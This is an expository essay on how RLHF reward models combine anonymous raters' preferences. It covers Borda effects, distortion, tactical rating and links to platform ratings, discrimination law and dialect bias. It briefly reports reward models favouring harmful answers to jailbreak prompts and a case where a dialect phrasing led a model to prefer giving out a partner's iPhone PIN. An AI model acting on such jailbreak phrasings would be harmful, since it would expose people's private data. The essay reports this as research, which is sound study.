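The result applies when the reward model lacks information about something that influences raters' choices, such as their income, mood or reading of the instructions. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

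*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short version of the proof. When the reward model fits the data as well as it can, its predicted average win rate for each answer equals the real one. Raising an answer's score always raises its predicted win rate, so answers with higher average win rates must have higher scores.

Shirali and colleagues show how this can favour an answer that few people love. Suppose there are three equal groups of readers. One loves long summaries, one loves short ones, and the third slightly prefers a medium length. The first two groups value their favourite at 4, a medium summary at 1 and the opposite extreme at 0. The third group values medium at 1 and the others at 0. Short and long summaries are each worth 1.33 on average, and medium ones only 1. But if people always pick what they value more, the medium summary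 wins two thirds of its comparisons and the others about 42% each, so the reward model ranks it first.

This may be reasonable. As Halpern and colleagues point out, Borda tends to choose compromises that no group strongly objects to, although its critics think it favors bland answers. A company might want compromise when its chatbot discusses religion but not when it writes poetry.

A Borda count also depends on which alternatives raters see, which is harder to defend. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, raising one answer's share of the sampled answers from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of two others. To see how often this could happen with real opinions, they estimated how much different political groups valued each option in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option came up for comparison could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions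 and the top choice for 136.

Near-duplicate answers cause similar trouble. Halpern and colleagues explain that if a language model produces many versions of the same answer, the extra copies can change the scores of unrelated answers. The developer normally controls which answers raters see, so it can influence the result without rating anything, perhaps without realising it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the reward model ranks answers by their average value to people if the hidden differences act like the same random noise on every answer. That condition would fairly describe tired raters who misjudge all answers equally often, but not the Pell Grant example, where the disagreement depends on income and concerns one kind of answer.

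In general, no method can reliably recover the average from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for raters who always choose what they value more, and Shirali and colleagues extended it to raters whose choices are partly random.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a more favourable result, that RLHF follows the majority on each pair if a single evaluator labels each comparison. InstructGPT's data mostly meets that condition, but following the majority is the problem for the low-income students.

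The theorems also assume more freedom than a real reward model has. A real one must score every answer to every prompt with the same parameters, so improving its fit for some answers can worsen it for others. Even unanimous agreement among raters doesn't guarantee that the model will rank answers as they did. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the model can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first, though this takes a specially constructed case.

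### How far short the result can fall

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much value people can lose because of the missing information. They measure this loss as distortion, which is the best average value people could have got from a model divided by the average value they actually get. A distortion of 2 means that people get half the average value they could have got.

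Their theorems assume that each person values every answer somewhere between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model, in which the parameter β sets how closely choices follow values. When β is 5, someone who values two answers at 1 and 0 chooses the one they value more 99% of the time, and someone who values them at 0.6 and 0.4 does so 73% of the time.

The proof that some loss is unavoidable uses a population like this one, with β at 5. A fifth of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The rest value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The minority nearly always chooses the special answer, and the majority often does too because its preference against it is weak. The special answer therefore wins only about half of its comparisons, even though it is worth 0.20 on average and each of the others is worth 0.08.

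No method that gets one comparison from each person could pick out the special answer. Gölz and colleagues proved that, when there are many possible answers, no such method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2, or 2.5 in this example. Without a limit on how far the chatbot can drift from the starting model, RLHF guarantees only that distortion won't exceed about 6.4. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It uses no reward model and trains the chatbot to give answers that people prefer at least half the time in direct comparisons with any other model's.

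Limiting the drift makes RLHF's worst case much worse, and the distortion can grow exponentially as β rises. Gölz and colleagues constructed a case in which the chatbot usually gives one of two answers, but raters nearly always compare these with a popular third answer that it hardly ever gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well but misjudges the two usual answers, so training favours the wrong one. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF can do this badly when raters compare answers from the starting model itself. These are worst cases, so they don't show how much ordinary users lose.

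In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026) used 2,387 people's real comparisons of chatbot answers to estimate what each person wanted. They then calculated how each would fare if a developer combined their preferences in various ways. By their estimates, some people would be worse off under anonymous RLHF than if the chatbot chose between answers at random.

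Some people were also worse off under a method designed to maximize total benefit, so the problem is not unique to RLHF. The calculation represents each person's preferences as a weighted sum of 15 features, a considerable simplification.

### Raters who vote tactically

Raters who understand how a company combines their choices may get a result they prefer by lying. Suppose three raters rank answer A first, B second and C third, while two others rank B first, C second and A third. If each rater judges every pair honestly, B wins seven comparisons, A six and C two, so B has the highest Borda count. If two of A's supporters falsely say they prefer C to B, B drops to five wins and A comes first.

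Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied how much harm raters could do by misreporting their preferences. They call a method strategyproof if no rater can get a better result by misreporting. Two existing methods for learning from people with different preferences were not strategyproof. Under one of them, a single rater could make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something the others didn't care about.

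Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total benefit to k raters. A classic voting theorem implies that such a method must follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two outcomes, and either can be terrible for the other raters. The proof assumes that raters care about the final model and that their preferences are weighted sums of known features. It also allows any combination of such preferences, including extreme ones that may never occur.

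In Wojtowicz and colleagues' model, ordinary anonymous RLHF has the same average effect as picking a rater at random for each question and doing what that rater would do. If raters' choices reliably follow their preferences, lying can't help them, because a false vote only makes the answer they dislike more likely.

The two results are compatible because they describe different situations. Wojtowicz and colleagues treat each question as a separate choice between two answers, so a rater can't help answer A by lying about answers B and C. They also leave out the drift penalty that can turn a 70% majority into near certainty.

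This result also gives a rough measure of the recruiter's power. A group that makes up 2% of the raters gets about 2% of the influence, even if it makes up 20% of the users.

Tactical rating probably matters little for today's chatbots, as Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge. Most paid raters have little to gain from steering a model, though at least one contractor has described choosing bad answers on purpose. Raters would have a stronger incentive to rate tactically if they knew their choices would shape how an AI allocates housing or discusses an election.

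### What better records could repair

Much of the lost information could be recovered without publishing anyone's name. If a population splits evenly between two answers, everyone may be indifferent, or there may be two firmly opposed camps. One choice per person can't distinguish these cases, but a second choice on a similar question can help, because indifferent people will often switch sides and committed people mostly won't. The company can link each person's choices with a code number instead of a name.

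Shirali and colleagues showed that linking pairs of ratings in this way allows a partial correction to DPO, which works without a reward model. Halpern and colleagues describe a stronger result, in which two comparisons per rater reveal the full range of preferences in a population, given assumptions about how those preferences are structured.

A developer with more information about the raters can do better still. Shirali and colleagues simulated raters who preferred long, short or medium-length text and trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 on their choices. When they used only the choices on which all three types agreed, the reward model matched the average preference in 93.9% of test cases, compared with 89.6% for anonymous data. But this method discards every comparison on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues proved that, with more than three types, any method of this kind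 must discard these comparisons to find the best model.

Linked records would also make tactical rating harder. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose estimating each rater's preferences separately and then taking the median, which one extreme rater can't move far. With enough data from each rater and some restrictions on what the model can do, a rater gains very little by lying.

Recording raters' backgrounds helps distinguish carelessness from real disagreement. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated 150 raters, 80% in one group and 20% in another, with five labels per item. As the groups disagreed about more items, majority voting became steadily worse at recovering the smaller group's view. A statistical model given each rater's group recovered both views fairly well, even when up to a quarter of the labels were random. It relied on the assumption that attentive raters in the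 same group would all agree, which is rarely true of real groups.

Knowing people's groups also lets a chatbot give them different answers. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) designed a method that extends the best possible distortion guarantee to every listed group at once, even when the groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training it on one simulated comparison per person. The worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 when everyone got the same mix of coffees.

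This could solve the Pell Grant problem, since low-income students could hear about the grant and others could skip it. But the chatbot would have to know which students were poor, and many might not want to tell it. This approach also wouldn't help with questions that a company wants to answer the same way for everyone.

A developer that has no information about its raters can try to estimate how much they disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tested the models on HH-RLHF, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, but left out which criterion each rater had used. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Scoring each answer by the bottom of its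 predicted range reduced this to 13%, and was almost as good at identifying helpful answers to ordinary prompts.

This caution can go too far. If a developer judged every answer by its harshest likely score, a frank reply about miracles that upset a few people might lose to an evasive one that satisfied nobody. The range of likely scores also comes from anonymous comparisons, so it can't reliably show how much is at stake for the people who disagree.

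Even complete records wouldn't determine how much weight each person's preferences should have. Shirali and colleagues would normally count everyone equally, but they call this a social and policy question and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. With anonymous data, the weights depend by default on who happened to do the rating. A company that kept linked records would have to choose the weights, and its critics could ask it to defend them.

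## Field studies of customers who rate workers

The damage from a shared prejudice depends on how common it is and how a company uses the scores. Field studies of platform workers can measure both, because platforms' records link ratings to earnings.

### From five stars to a thumb

*Scale dichotomization reduces customer racial discrimination and income inequality* (Botelho, Jun and colleagues, 2025) analyses 69,971 customer ratings from a platform in the US and Canada that matches customers with people who do jobs around the home. Customers used to rate each job from one to five stars. Then the platform switched to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down without announcing the change. Because nobody could adjust their behaviour in advance, the researchers could treat the switch as a natural experiment.

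Under the star system, non-white workers received slightly lower ratings than white workers and earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned for the same work. Both gaps disappeared after the switch. Rotman School of Management's *When star ratings turn sour* adds that the new system asked customers whether they would use the worker again, and that workers who joined after the switch showed no racial difference in earnings for the same job. These workers are the clearest test because star ratings had never affected their pay. The table combines Rotman's figures with those in Rice Business' *Thumbs Up*.

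| | White workers | Non-white workers |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, five-star scale | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Share of ratings with all five stars | 86.9% | 83.4% |
| Share of ratings with a thumbs-up | 95.9% | 95.4% |

Botelho and colleagues think a five-star scale lets customers act on mild prejudice. A customer can take one star off good work and still feel generous, because four out of five sounds like praise. With a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating, a customer can only mark a worker down by calling good work bad, which few people will do.

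Some customers must have given non-white workers considerably fewer than four stars. If 3.5 customers in every 100 had given four stars instead of five, the average would have fallen by 0.035, only half the difference in the table.

A before-and-after comparison also can't rule out that something else changed at the same time. The researchers therefore ran online experiments in which people rated fictional workers of different races whose work was equally good. In one, with 652 participants, using thumbs up or down made the most difference among people with "modern racist" beliefs, meaning a reluctance to acknowledge racial inequality. Two more, with 1,435 and 528 participants, tested the explanation that a two-way choice makes people focus on whether the work was good.

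*A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*, the researchers' summary, also reports a test of new instructions for the five-star scale. When the researchers told people to consider only whether the work was good or bad, participants with stronger modern racist beliefs rated non-white workers more favourably than similar people without that instruction. In the Erb Institute's *How One Simple Design Change Helped Eliminate Racial Bias in Customer Ratings*, Katherine DeCelles, one of the researchers, calls this the most interesting discovery. It suggests that the question people think they are answering matters more than the number of rating options.

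The platform study covered only male workers, so it can't show whether switching from stars to thumbs up or down would also help women. Any gap is also hard to detect when 95% of ratings are positive, as they are under thumbs. Under the star system, non-white workers were 27% more likely than white workers to get less than the top mark (16.6% against 13.1%). Under thumbs, they were still 12% more likely to get a thumbs down (4.6% against 4.1%), although a difference that small may be chance.

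In four earlier experiments, reported in *Simulation Experiments On (The Absence of) Ratings Bias in Reputation Systems*, Thebault-Spieker, Kluver and colleagues (2017) showed crowdworkers a piece of freelance work, such as a critique of a school essay, alongside a photograph of its supposed author. Some critiques were complete, and others were missing the middle sentences of every paragraph. Raters reliably scored the complete work higher, but the supposed author's race and gender made no significant difference.

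The two sets of findings are compatible. Thebault-Spieker and colleagues calculated that any bias in their experiments was very probably smaller than 0.2 stars, and the gap on the home-services platform was only 0.07 stars. People in an online study may also guess its purpose and rate more fairly than they would after hiring a real worker.

### How seven hundredths of a star became 9% of pay

The platform used each worker's average rating to set their share of the revenue from later jobs. Franklin explains in *Racial earning gap in gig work eliminated through new rating system* that a difference of a tenth of a star or less can put a worker in a lower pay bracket.

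Suppose, with invented figures, that a worker keeps $55 of a $100 job if his average rating is at least 4.75, and $50 if it is lower. A worker averaging 4.72 then earns 91 cents for every dollar earned by one averaging 4.79. A customer who withheld a star saw only a small change in the average, but under the pay rule that change reduced the worker's pay on every later job. In reality, some workers of each race would have fallen on either side of any cutoff, so a 9% gap between the groups implies larger steps in pay than the one in this example, or more of them.

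Prejudiced customers caused the difference in ratings, but the platform chose to let a few hundredths of a star affect pay. It could have kept the ratings and paid everyone above 4.5 stars the same.

### Servers in a restaurant chain

Small gaps also appear where the rated workers are ordinary employees. Brookings' *How customer feedback surveys perpetuate workplace inequality* describes a study of a casual-dining chain with more than 500 restaurants across the US. Customers paid on a tablet at the table and were then asked to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely they were to recommend the restaurant. Managers used the answer as a key measure of the server's performance, although the question was about the restaurant.

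The researchers analysed nine months of data from 25 restaurants in the Pacific Northwest in 2016. They linked 259,281 completed surveys to the server at each table and to records of orders, shifts and employment. They inferred servers' race and gender from their names, which introduces some errors. The restaurants assigned customers to servers in rotation, so each server met a similar mix of people. They also adjusted for experience, speed of service, sales skills, how busy the shift was, and the survey's low response rate (18%).

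Servers from racial minorities scored 0.6% lower than white servers, and women scored 0.8% lower than men. White women and minority servers of both sexes scored 1.0% to 1.3% lower than white men. Women were also two percentage points less likely to get a perfect score, even though most servers are women.

The median server averaged 8.75, so a gap of 1.0% to 1.3% is about a tenth of a point. Because most servers' scores were close together, losing a tenth of a point moved a server from the middle of the ranking to the 42nd percentile, and gaining a tenth moved them to the 60th. Brookings says that a lower position raises the risk of worse shifts and fewer hours, but does not estimate the lost pay.

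Customers may have been responding to something the records missed, such as a server's manner or accent. To test this, the researchers compared members of the restaurant's loyalty programme with other customers, reasoning that a server's unrecorded traits should affect both groups equally, whereas stereotypes should matter less to people who know the staff. They also checked whether race and gender still predicted a server's scores after accounting for the server's past scores.

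The researchers concluded that racial bias was closely linked to customers' uncertainty about the service, and that bias against women came from assumptions about status that better information would do less to change. The loyalty test isn't decisive, because regular customers may also get used to an accent they once found hard to follow. The test using past scores probably understates any bias, since those scores came from the same kinds of customers.

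### Why an ordinary ride gets five stars

These gaps matter partly because customers use so little of the scale. Rice Business reports that 85% of ratings on the home-services platform were five stars. Thebault-Spieker and colleagues cite findings that 94% of Airbnb properties averaged 4.5 or 5 stars. They also cite findings that public ratings on oDesk, a freelance site that later became Upwork, rose over time, which economists call rating inflation.

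Platforms encourage lenient ratings. *A Theory of Likes* (2024) quotes Uber telling riders that five stars "means the ride went without issues", while a lower rating prompts a request for feedback. The motive may be sales. In the paper's model, a platform that wants to maximize sales sets a more lenient standard for approval than one that wants to give buyers the most value.

Rating inflation makes it hard to guess what a score means. If a platform removes drivers who average below 4.6, a driver rated only four or five can lose the job once more than 40% of passengers choose four, even if those passengers meant "good".

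The wording of a rating scale can also affect scores. Lambin and Palikot (2026), in *Fighting discrimination with reputation*, studied BlaBlaCar, a French platform on which drivers sell spare seats on long journeys. In 2016 the platform renamed its top grade from "Extraordinary" to "Perfect" and the next grade down from "Excellent" to "Very good". Average ratings rose, although the tone of passengers' written comments hardly changed.

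The oDesk researchers also studied the site's private ratings, which workers couldn't trace to a particular client, and regarded them as more honest than the public ones. This supports the idea that people are more candid when the person they judge can't identify them. It doesn't show that they are fairer, since a prejudiced client can also be candid.

On rating inflation, Botelho and colleagues argue that a platform loses little by abandoning a scale on which nearly everyone gets full marks. BlaBlaCar's history suggests that it may lose some information. Until 2014 the site asked only whether passengers would travel with the driver again, much like the thumbs question. Lambin and Palikot measured how well one rating predicted the tone of the driver's next ten written reviews. Ratings under the old two-way system explained 0.5% of the variation in tone, compared with 3.7% for the latest five-star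 version. Both figures are low, partly because software estimated the tone, but the five-star scale carried much more information.

Some of this information might be recoverable. *Two is better than one* (2026) proves that a platform can usually rank items better by asking each half of its users a different two-way question than by asking everyone the same one. A ride service, for example, might ask half its passengers whether the ride was acceptable and the other half whether it was among their best. However, the proof concerns accuracy, not discrimination, and asking whether a ride was among someone's best could again let mild prejudice affect ratings, which the thumbs system had prevented.

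### Can a firm act on its customers' prejudice?

Alex Rosenblat, Karen Levy, Solon Barocas and Tim Hwang used Uber to show how customer ratings could indirectly introduce discrimination into employment. A firm in the US may not dismiss workers because of their race. But if it dismisses anyone whose average rating falls below a threshold, and biased passengers give drivers of some races lower ratings, it may dismiss more drivers of those races without considering race.

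The law professor Noah Zatz makes the same argument with the example of a taxi company whose customers prefer white drivers. If the company hired more white drivers to please them, it would be discriminating intentionally, even if its only motive was profit. If it instead let customers vote on which drivers to keep and only counted the votes, the same people would lose their jobs, but the company could say that it never looked at anyone's race. Zatz says this "launders out the firm's discriminatory intent".

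Zatz argues that a platform can act against customers' prejudice, even though it has to care what they think and can't read their minds. The platform chooses the question, the scale and what happens to the scores. It could look for prejudiced comments, or give less weight to customers whose ratings follow a racial pattern. He adds that US courts already expect employers to protect workers from harassment by customers. The Supreme Court has also refused to let an employer avoid a ban on unequal pensions by sending its staff to outside firms that paid women less.

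These arguments concern what a company could be doing. A lawsuit was an attempt to find out whether Uber's ratings actually caused non-white drivers to lose their jobs more often.

### What *Liu v. Uber* settled

Thomas Liu, an Asian driver from Hawaii who speaks with a slight accent, lost his Uber account in 2015 when his average rating fell below 4.6. He sued in 2020 on behalf of non-white drivers and told Fortune (2020) that the cut-off removed anyone who "looked different, dressed different, talked different". Uber replied that it took steps to limit bias, such as ignoring low ratings caused by traffic.

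Liu claimed disparate treatment and disparate impact under US civil rights law. Disparate treatment means that a firm intentionally treats people differently because of their race, while disparate impact means that an apparently neutral practice harms one race more than another. Liu pointed out that Uber had itself cited research on customers' prejudice to explain why its app didn't allow tips.

To show a disparity, his lawyers emailed about 20,000 Uber drivers who were their clients and asked whether Uber had deactivated them because of low star ratings. About a fifth replied. Roughly 24% of Black respondents and 25% of Asian respondents said yes, compared with 17% of white respondents.

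In *Liu v. Uber Technologies Inc* (2022), the federal trial court in northern California called the survey "essentially meaningless" because it compared the wrong groups. In the judge's example, Uber removes five of 100 white drivers and five of 100 Black drivers for low ratings, and another 15 white drivers and five Black drivers for other reasons. Half of the removed Black drivers would then blame their ratings, but only a quarter of the removed white drivers would, even though Uber had removed the same share of each group for low ratings. The lawyers needed to compare drivers removed for low ratings with all drivers of the same race.

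Many drivers had also misunderstood the question. Among those who said no and answered a follow-up email, more than half had never lost their accounts.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the lawsuit in *Thomas Liu v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (2024). It accepted that research on customers' prejudice "raises an important concern about rating systems", but held that general research could not show what was happening at Uber. It also rejected the claim of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a policy will harm a group is not the same as intending the harm. The ruling does not bind later courts.

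The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, asked the court to rehear the case. In its *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2024), the agency argued that the judges had demanded proof too early. Only Uber knew how many drivers of each race it had removed for low ratings, and Liu could not make Uber hand over its records until his case got past this first stage. The brief also quotes the trial judge, who thought it "hardly fanciful to suspect" that the practice harmed minority drivers.

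The case did not settle whether Uber's data showed bias, because the courts ruled on what Liu had to allege before he could see the data, and nobody tested it. The ruling on intent supports Rosenblat and colleagues' worry, since a firm that knows its customers are prejudiced can act on their ratings without committing intentional discrimination. Workers can still claim disparate impact, but in practice the claim may depend on figures that only the firm has.

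### When reviews reduce discrimination

Without ratings, customers don't become neutral. They fall back on names, photographs and stereotypes, and ratings can correct these.

BlaBlaCar passengers see a driver's name, photograph and reviews before choosing whom to travel with. Lambin and Palikot collected more than 550,000 listings from 2017 to 2019 and compared drivers of Arab or African origin with otherwise similar drivers. The gap between the two groups was largest for drivers with few reviews.

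| Driver's reviews | Fewer seats sold by minority drivers | Less revenue for minority drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| 6–15 | 8.3% | 8.2% |
| More than 15 | 1.7% | 3.3% |

Drivers with many reviews might differ from newcomers in other ways, so the researchers used a rail strike in spring 2018 to isolate the effect of reviews. Trains stopped on two days out of every five, and drivers who happened to travel on those days sold about 50% more seats and so collected reviews faster. After the strike, minority newcomers who had driven on a strike day earned €2.86 more per trip than those who hadn't, compared with a gain of €1.78 for other newcomers. The difference between the two gains is only weakly significant. Experienced drivers gained nothing measurable, as one would expect if reviews matter most to people without a reputation.

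Lambin and Palikot then estimated what passengers had expected. In their model, passengers booked as if a new minority driver would deserve 3.06 out of 5, but after the ride they gave these drivers an average of 4.92. Among experienced drivers, minority drivers scored about a tenth of a grade lower than others. Lambin and Palikot model this gap as a real difference in quality, though some of it could be the bias that Botelho and colleagues found. Even if the whole gap were due to prejudice, the ratings would still be far less prejudiced than the expectations they replaced.

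By the same estimates, minority drivers did more than other newcomers to bring about this correction. They started with prices 7.2% below the most profitable level, compared with 4.7% for other newcomers, and put more effort into earning good reviews.

Studies in other markets had similar results. Lambin and Palikot describe experiments in which Airbnb hosts were 19 percentage points less likely to accept guests with African American-sounding names. When guests had a single positive review, the gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In *The Global Platform Economy*, Lehdonvirta, Kässi and colleagues (2018) analysed six months of transactions on a site for online freelancers and interviewed 107 workers in Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. They found that platform-generated evidence of a worker's quality helped workers from emerging economies most, but only partly overcame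 clients' poor impressions of their countries.

*No matter what the name, we're all the same?* (Abramova, 2022) describes an experiment on ridesharing choices in which European participants avoided male drivers with Middle Eastern names. Good reviews and lower prices made up for only part of the disadvantage. Participants strongly disliked the idea of hiding names, so that was not an easy solution.

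The effect of a rating depends largely on what it replaces. On BlaBlaCar, ratings replaced passengers' guesses about strangers, which were often badly wrong. On the home-services platform, ratings also went into a formula for pay. The formula had no stereotypes for ratings to correct, so a small bias in the ratings lowered the pay of the workers it disadvantaged.

This also complicates the case for thumbs. In Lambin and Palikot's model, newcomers from minorities can expect to make €32.7 less profit over their time on the platform than other newcomers. More informative ratings would cut the gap to €26.0, and less informative ones would raise it to €39.1. Switching to thumbs might therefore remove prejudice from a platform's ratings but make it harder for good drivers to overcome prejudice in bookings, so thumbs look more suitable where ratings set pay than where customers use ratings to choose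 between strangers.

A platform can also change how scores affect its search results, without trying to change the raters. Smit and Santos (2026), in *Fairness Dynamics in Digital Economy Platforms with Biased Ratings*, modelled users who sometimes report good work by a marginalised group as bad. In their model, promoting highly rated workers gave users better service but reduced demand for that group. Reserving some places in the search results for the group made the outcome much fairer with little harm to users, even when the platform had only a rough idea of how biased the ratings were.

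### From rating workers to comparing answers

Raters who train chatbots choose between two options, as customers do in the thumbs system, but they compare two answers instead of judging whether one piece of work was good enough. They have to choose one answer even when both are good, though two good workers could both get a thumbs up. A slight dislike of one answer's style or subject can therefore decide the result. In this respect, a comparison is closer to the choice between four and five stars, where Botelho and colleagues think mild prejudice affects ratings.

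Reinforcement learning can also amplify a small bias in comparisons, much as the platform's pay rule did. Suppose two kinds of answer are equally good, and nine in ten raters choose between them at random while the tenth always rejects the same kind. The rejected kind wins 45% of its comparisons, and with a drift penalty of 0.1, training could cut its share of the chatbot's answers from 50% to 12%.

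Turning a rater's eight-point preference into a winner and a loser afterwards wouldn't reproduce the thumbs result either, because bias fell in the experiments when people thought about whether the work was good or bad as they rated it. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent is to ask whether each answer meets a stated requirement and let both answers pass. Botelho and colleagues similarly suggest having customers rate workers by marking several well-defined criteria yes or no. Rubrics and the thumbs that users give chatbots can both work this way, but none of these experiments tested ratings of AI answers.

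The encouraging evidence from BlaBlaCar and Airbnb applies less well to AI training. Reviews helped there because they told people about an individual whom they would otherwise have judged by group. A reward model instead applies what it learned from rated answers to answers nobody has rated. If raters slightly mark down answers in a dialect, more ratings from the same people will train the reward model more firmly to score that dialect lower, rather than to score each new answer on its merits.

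## Studies of whether raters' labels disadvantage particular groups

Of the dialects that raters might mark down, researchers have studied African American English most thoroughly. It is common among Black Americans, though many don't use it and some other people do. Early studies looked at toxicity labels, which record whether text is hateful, abusive or otherwise offensive. Recent ones test reward models and chatbots.

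### Dialect and toxicity labels

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two widely used collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers. One had about 25,000 tweets with at least three labels each, and the other had about 100,000 with five each. The researchers estimated each tweet's dialect from its words, using a model that others had built from 60 million tweets and US census data. The estimated chance that a tweet was in African American English had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 with the label "abusive" in the larger one.

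These correlations don't prove that the raters were unfair. The smaller collection's designers found tweets by searching for terms from a hate speech database, which might have turned up more offensive tweets in one dialect than in another.

Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection and compared its errors on tweets that were not in its training data. "White-aligned" tweets use wording more typical of white Americans.

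| Classifier's error | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection: wrongly marks a tweet "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Smaller collection: wrongly passes a tweet as harmless | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Larger collection: wrongly marks a tweet "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Larger collection: wrongly passes a tweet as harmless | 4.2% | 30.5% |

An error here is a label from the classifier that differs from the raters' label. The first classifier marked as offensive almost half of the African American English tweets that raters had not, so it was harsher on the dialect than the raters were. Its overall accuracy would have hidden this, because it was right more often about African American English (94.3%) than about white-aligned English (87.5%).

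The pattern also appeared in 5.4 million tweets by people who had reported their race. The first classifier gave tweets by Black users an average 20% chance of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for white users. Sap and colleagues assumed that neither group's tweets were really more toxic on average. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found a similar bias in all the classifiers.

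Better raters might not remove the bias entirely. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that a classifier can learn a false link between a dialect and abuse even when every label is correct. If most of the dialect's tweets in the training data happen to be abusive, the classifier may treat the dialect itself as a sign of abuse.

Sap and colleagues used 1,351 tweets to test whether raters' labels change when they are prompted to think about a tweet's dialect or its author's race. They gave one group of crowdworkers only the text, told a second group which dialect each tweet was probably in, and asked a third to consider the author's likely race. Workers who saw only the text said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone, compared with 33.1% among workers who were told the dialect and 30.1% among those asked to consider race.

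The difference suggests that some raters had misread the dialect. They may, for example, have taken a greeting between Black friends as an insult until they learned who had probably written it. But raters who are thinking about race may also hold back for fear of seeming prejudiced, so the lower figures aren't necessarily more accurate. About three quarters of the raters were white.

### Which raters gave harsher labels

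A second study, *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), tested whether raters' identities and beliefs predicted their labels. The researchers had 641 Americans rate the same 15 posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English and five contained swearing. Participants also answered questions about their politics and attitudes, including a scale of modern racist beliefs, such as denying racial inequality.

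People who scored higher on this scale were much less likely to call the prejudiced posts racist. The correlation was −0.57, so scores accounted for about a third of the variation between raters. Higher scorers were also slightly more likely to call the posts in African American English racist, with a correlation of 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Scores didn't significantly predict how offensive raters found these posts.

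In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post. Conservative raters found posts in African American English somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberal raters did. The link between racist beliefs and finding these posts offensive just missed statistical significance.

The researchers had expected white raters to judge African American English more harshly than Black raters would, but found no significant difference in either study. About 13% of the participants in the first study were Black, so that study could have missed a small difference. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a racially balanced group of raters would produce different labels. The evidence that raters' beliefs affect labels is strong for posts that attack Black people and much weaker for posts in African American English.

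Sap and colleagues also compared the ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector made by Jigsaw, which is owned by Google's parent company. For the prejudiced posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on the racist beliefs scale, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference was just short of statistically significant. For posts in African American English, the detector's scores matched the ratings of some groups, including people who believe there is one correct way to use English, better than those of others. The researchers called this a pilot study, and it can't show that people with these beliefs labelled the detector's training data.

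### Reward models and dialect

Reward models could learn similar habits from preference data. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. They removed the programming questions, leaving 1,843 items, and used software to translate the questions and answers into African American English.

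All 17 models chose the better answer less often after translation. Their accuracy fell by an average of four percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. When a question in standard English asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone, one model preferred the answer that refused, but it preferred an answer that gave a PIN when the question became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

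The models also scored translated answers lower than the originals, even when the question was in African American English. Training on these scores would therefore push a chatbot to reply in standard English to people who don't write in it.

However, the translation may partly explain this result. Dialect speakers who checked one part of the software rated its output 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. A reward model might therefore have given lower scores because the writing was awkward, rather than because it was in the dialect.

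The results for text written by people support this doubt. Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs of texts, each made up of a real text in African American English and a person's translation of it into standard English. Six models preferred standard English, nine preferred African American English and two showed no clear preference. This test has its own weakness, because reward models learn to score answers to questions, and most of these texts were social media posts that weren't answering one.

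It is also unclear whether a chatbot should reply in the user's dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English found a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Choosing a worse answer because of how someone phrased a question is more clearly a fault.

A newer test found smaller and less consistent effects. Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in standard English and African American English, each time with the same correct answer. Eight of the models gave significantly different scores depending on the dialect of the question. On average, they favoured standard English for problems about algorithms and African American English for problems about logic and planning, but all the differences were small.

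These differences would not necessarily affect a chatbot's training, because taking half a point off every answer to a question does not change which one ranks highest. Mire and colleagues' results matter more for training because they include cases where the dialect changed which answer ranked highest.

Neither project shows whether the raters caused these preferences. Mire and colleagues found little African American English in the data used to train reward models, so the preferences may instead result from too few training examples. They also note that little is known about who labels most preference data.

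### Whose opinions reward models favour

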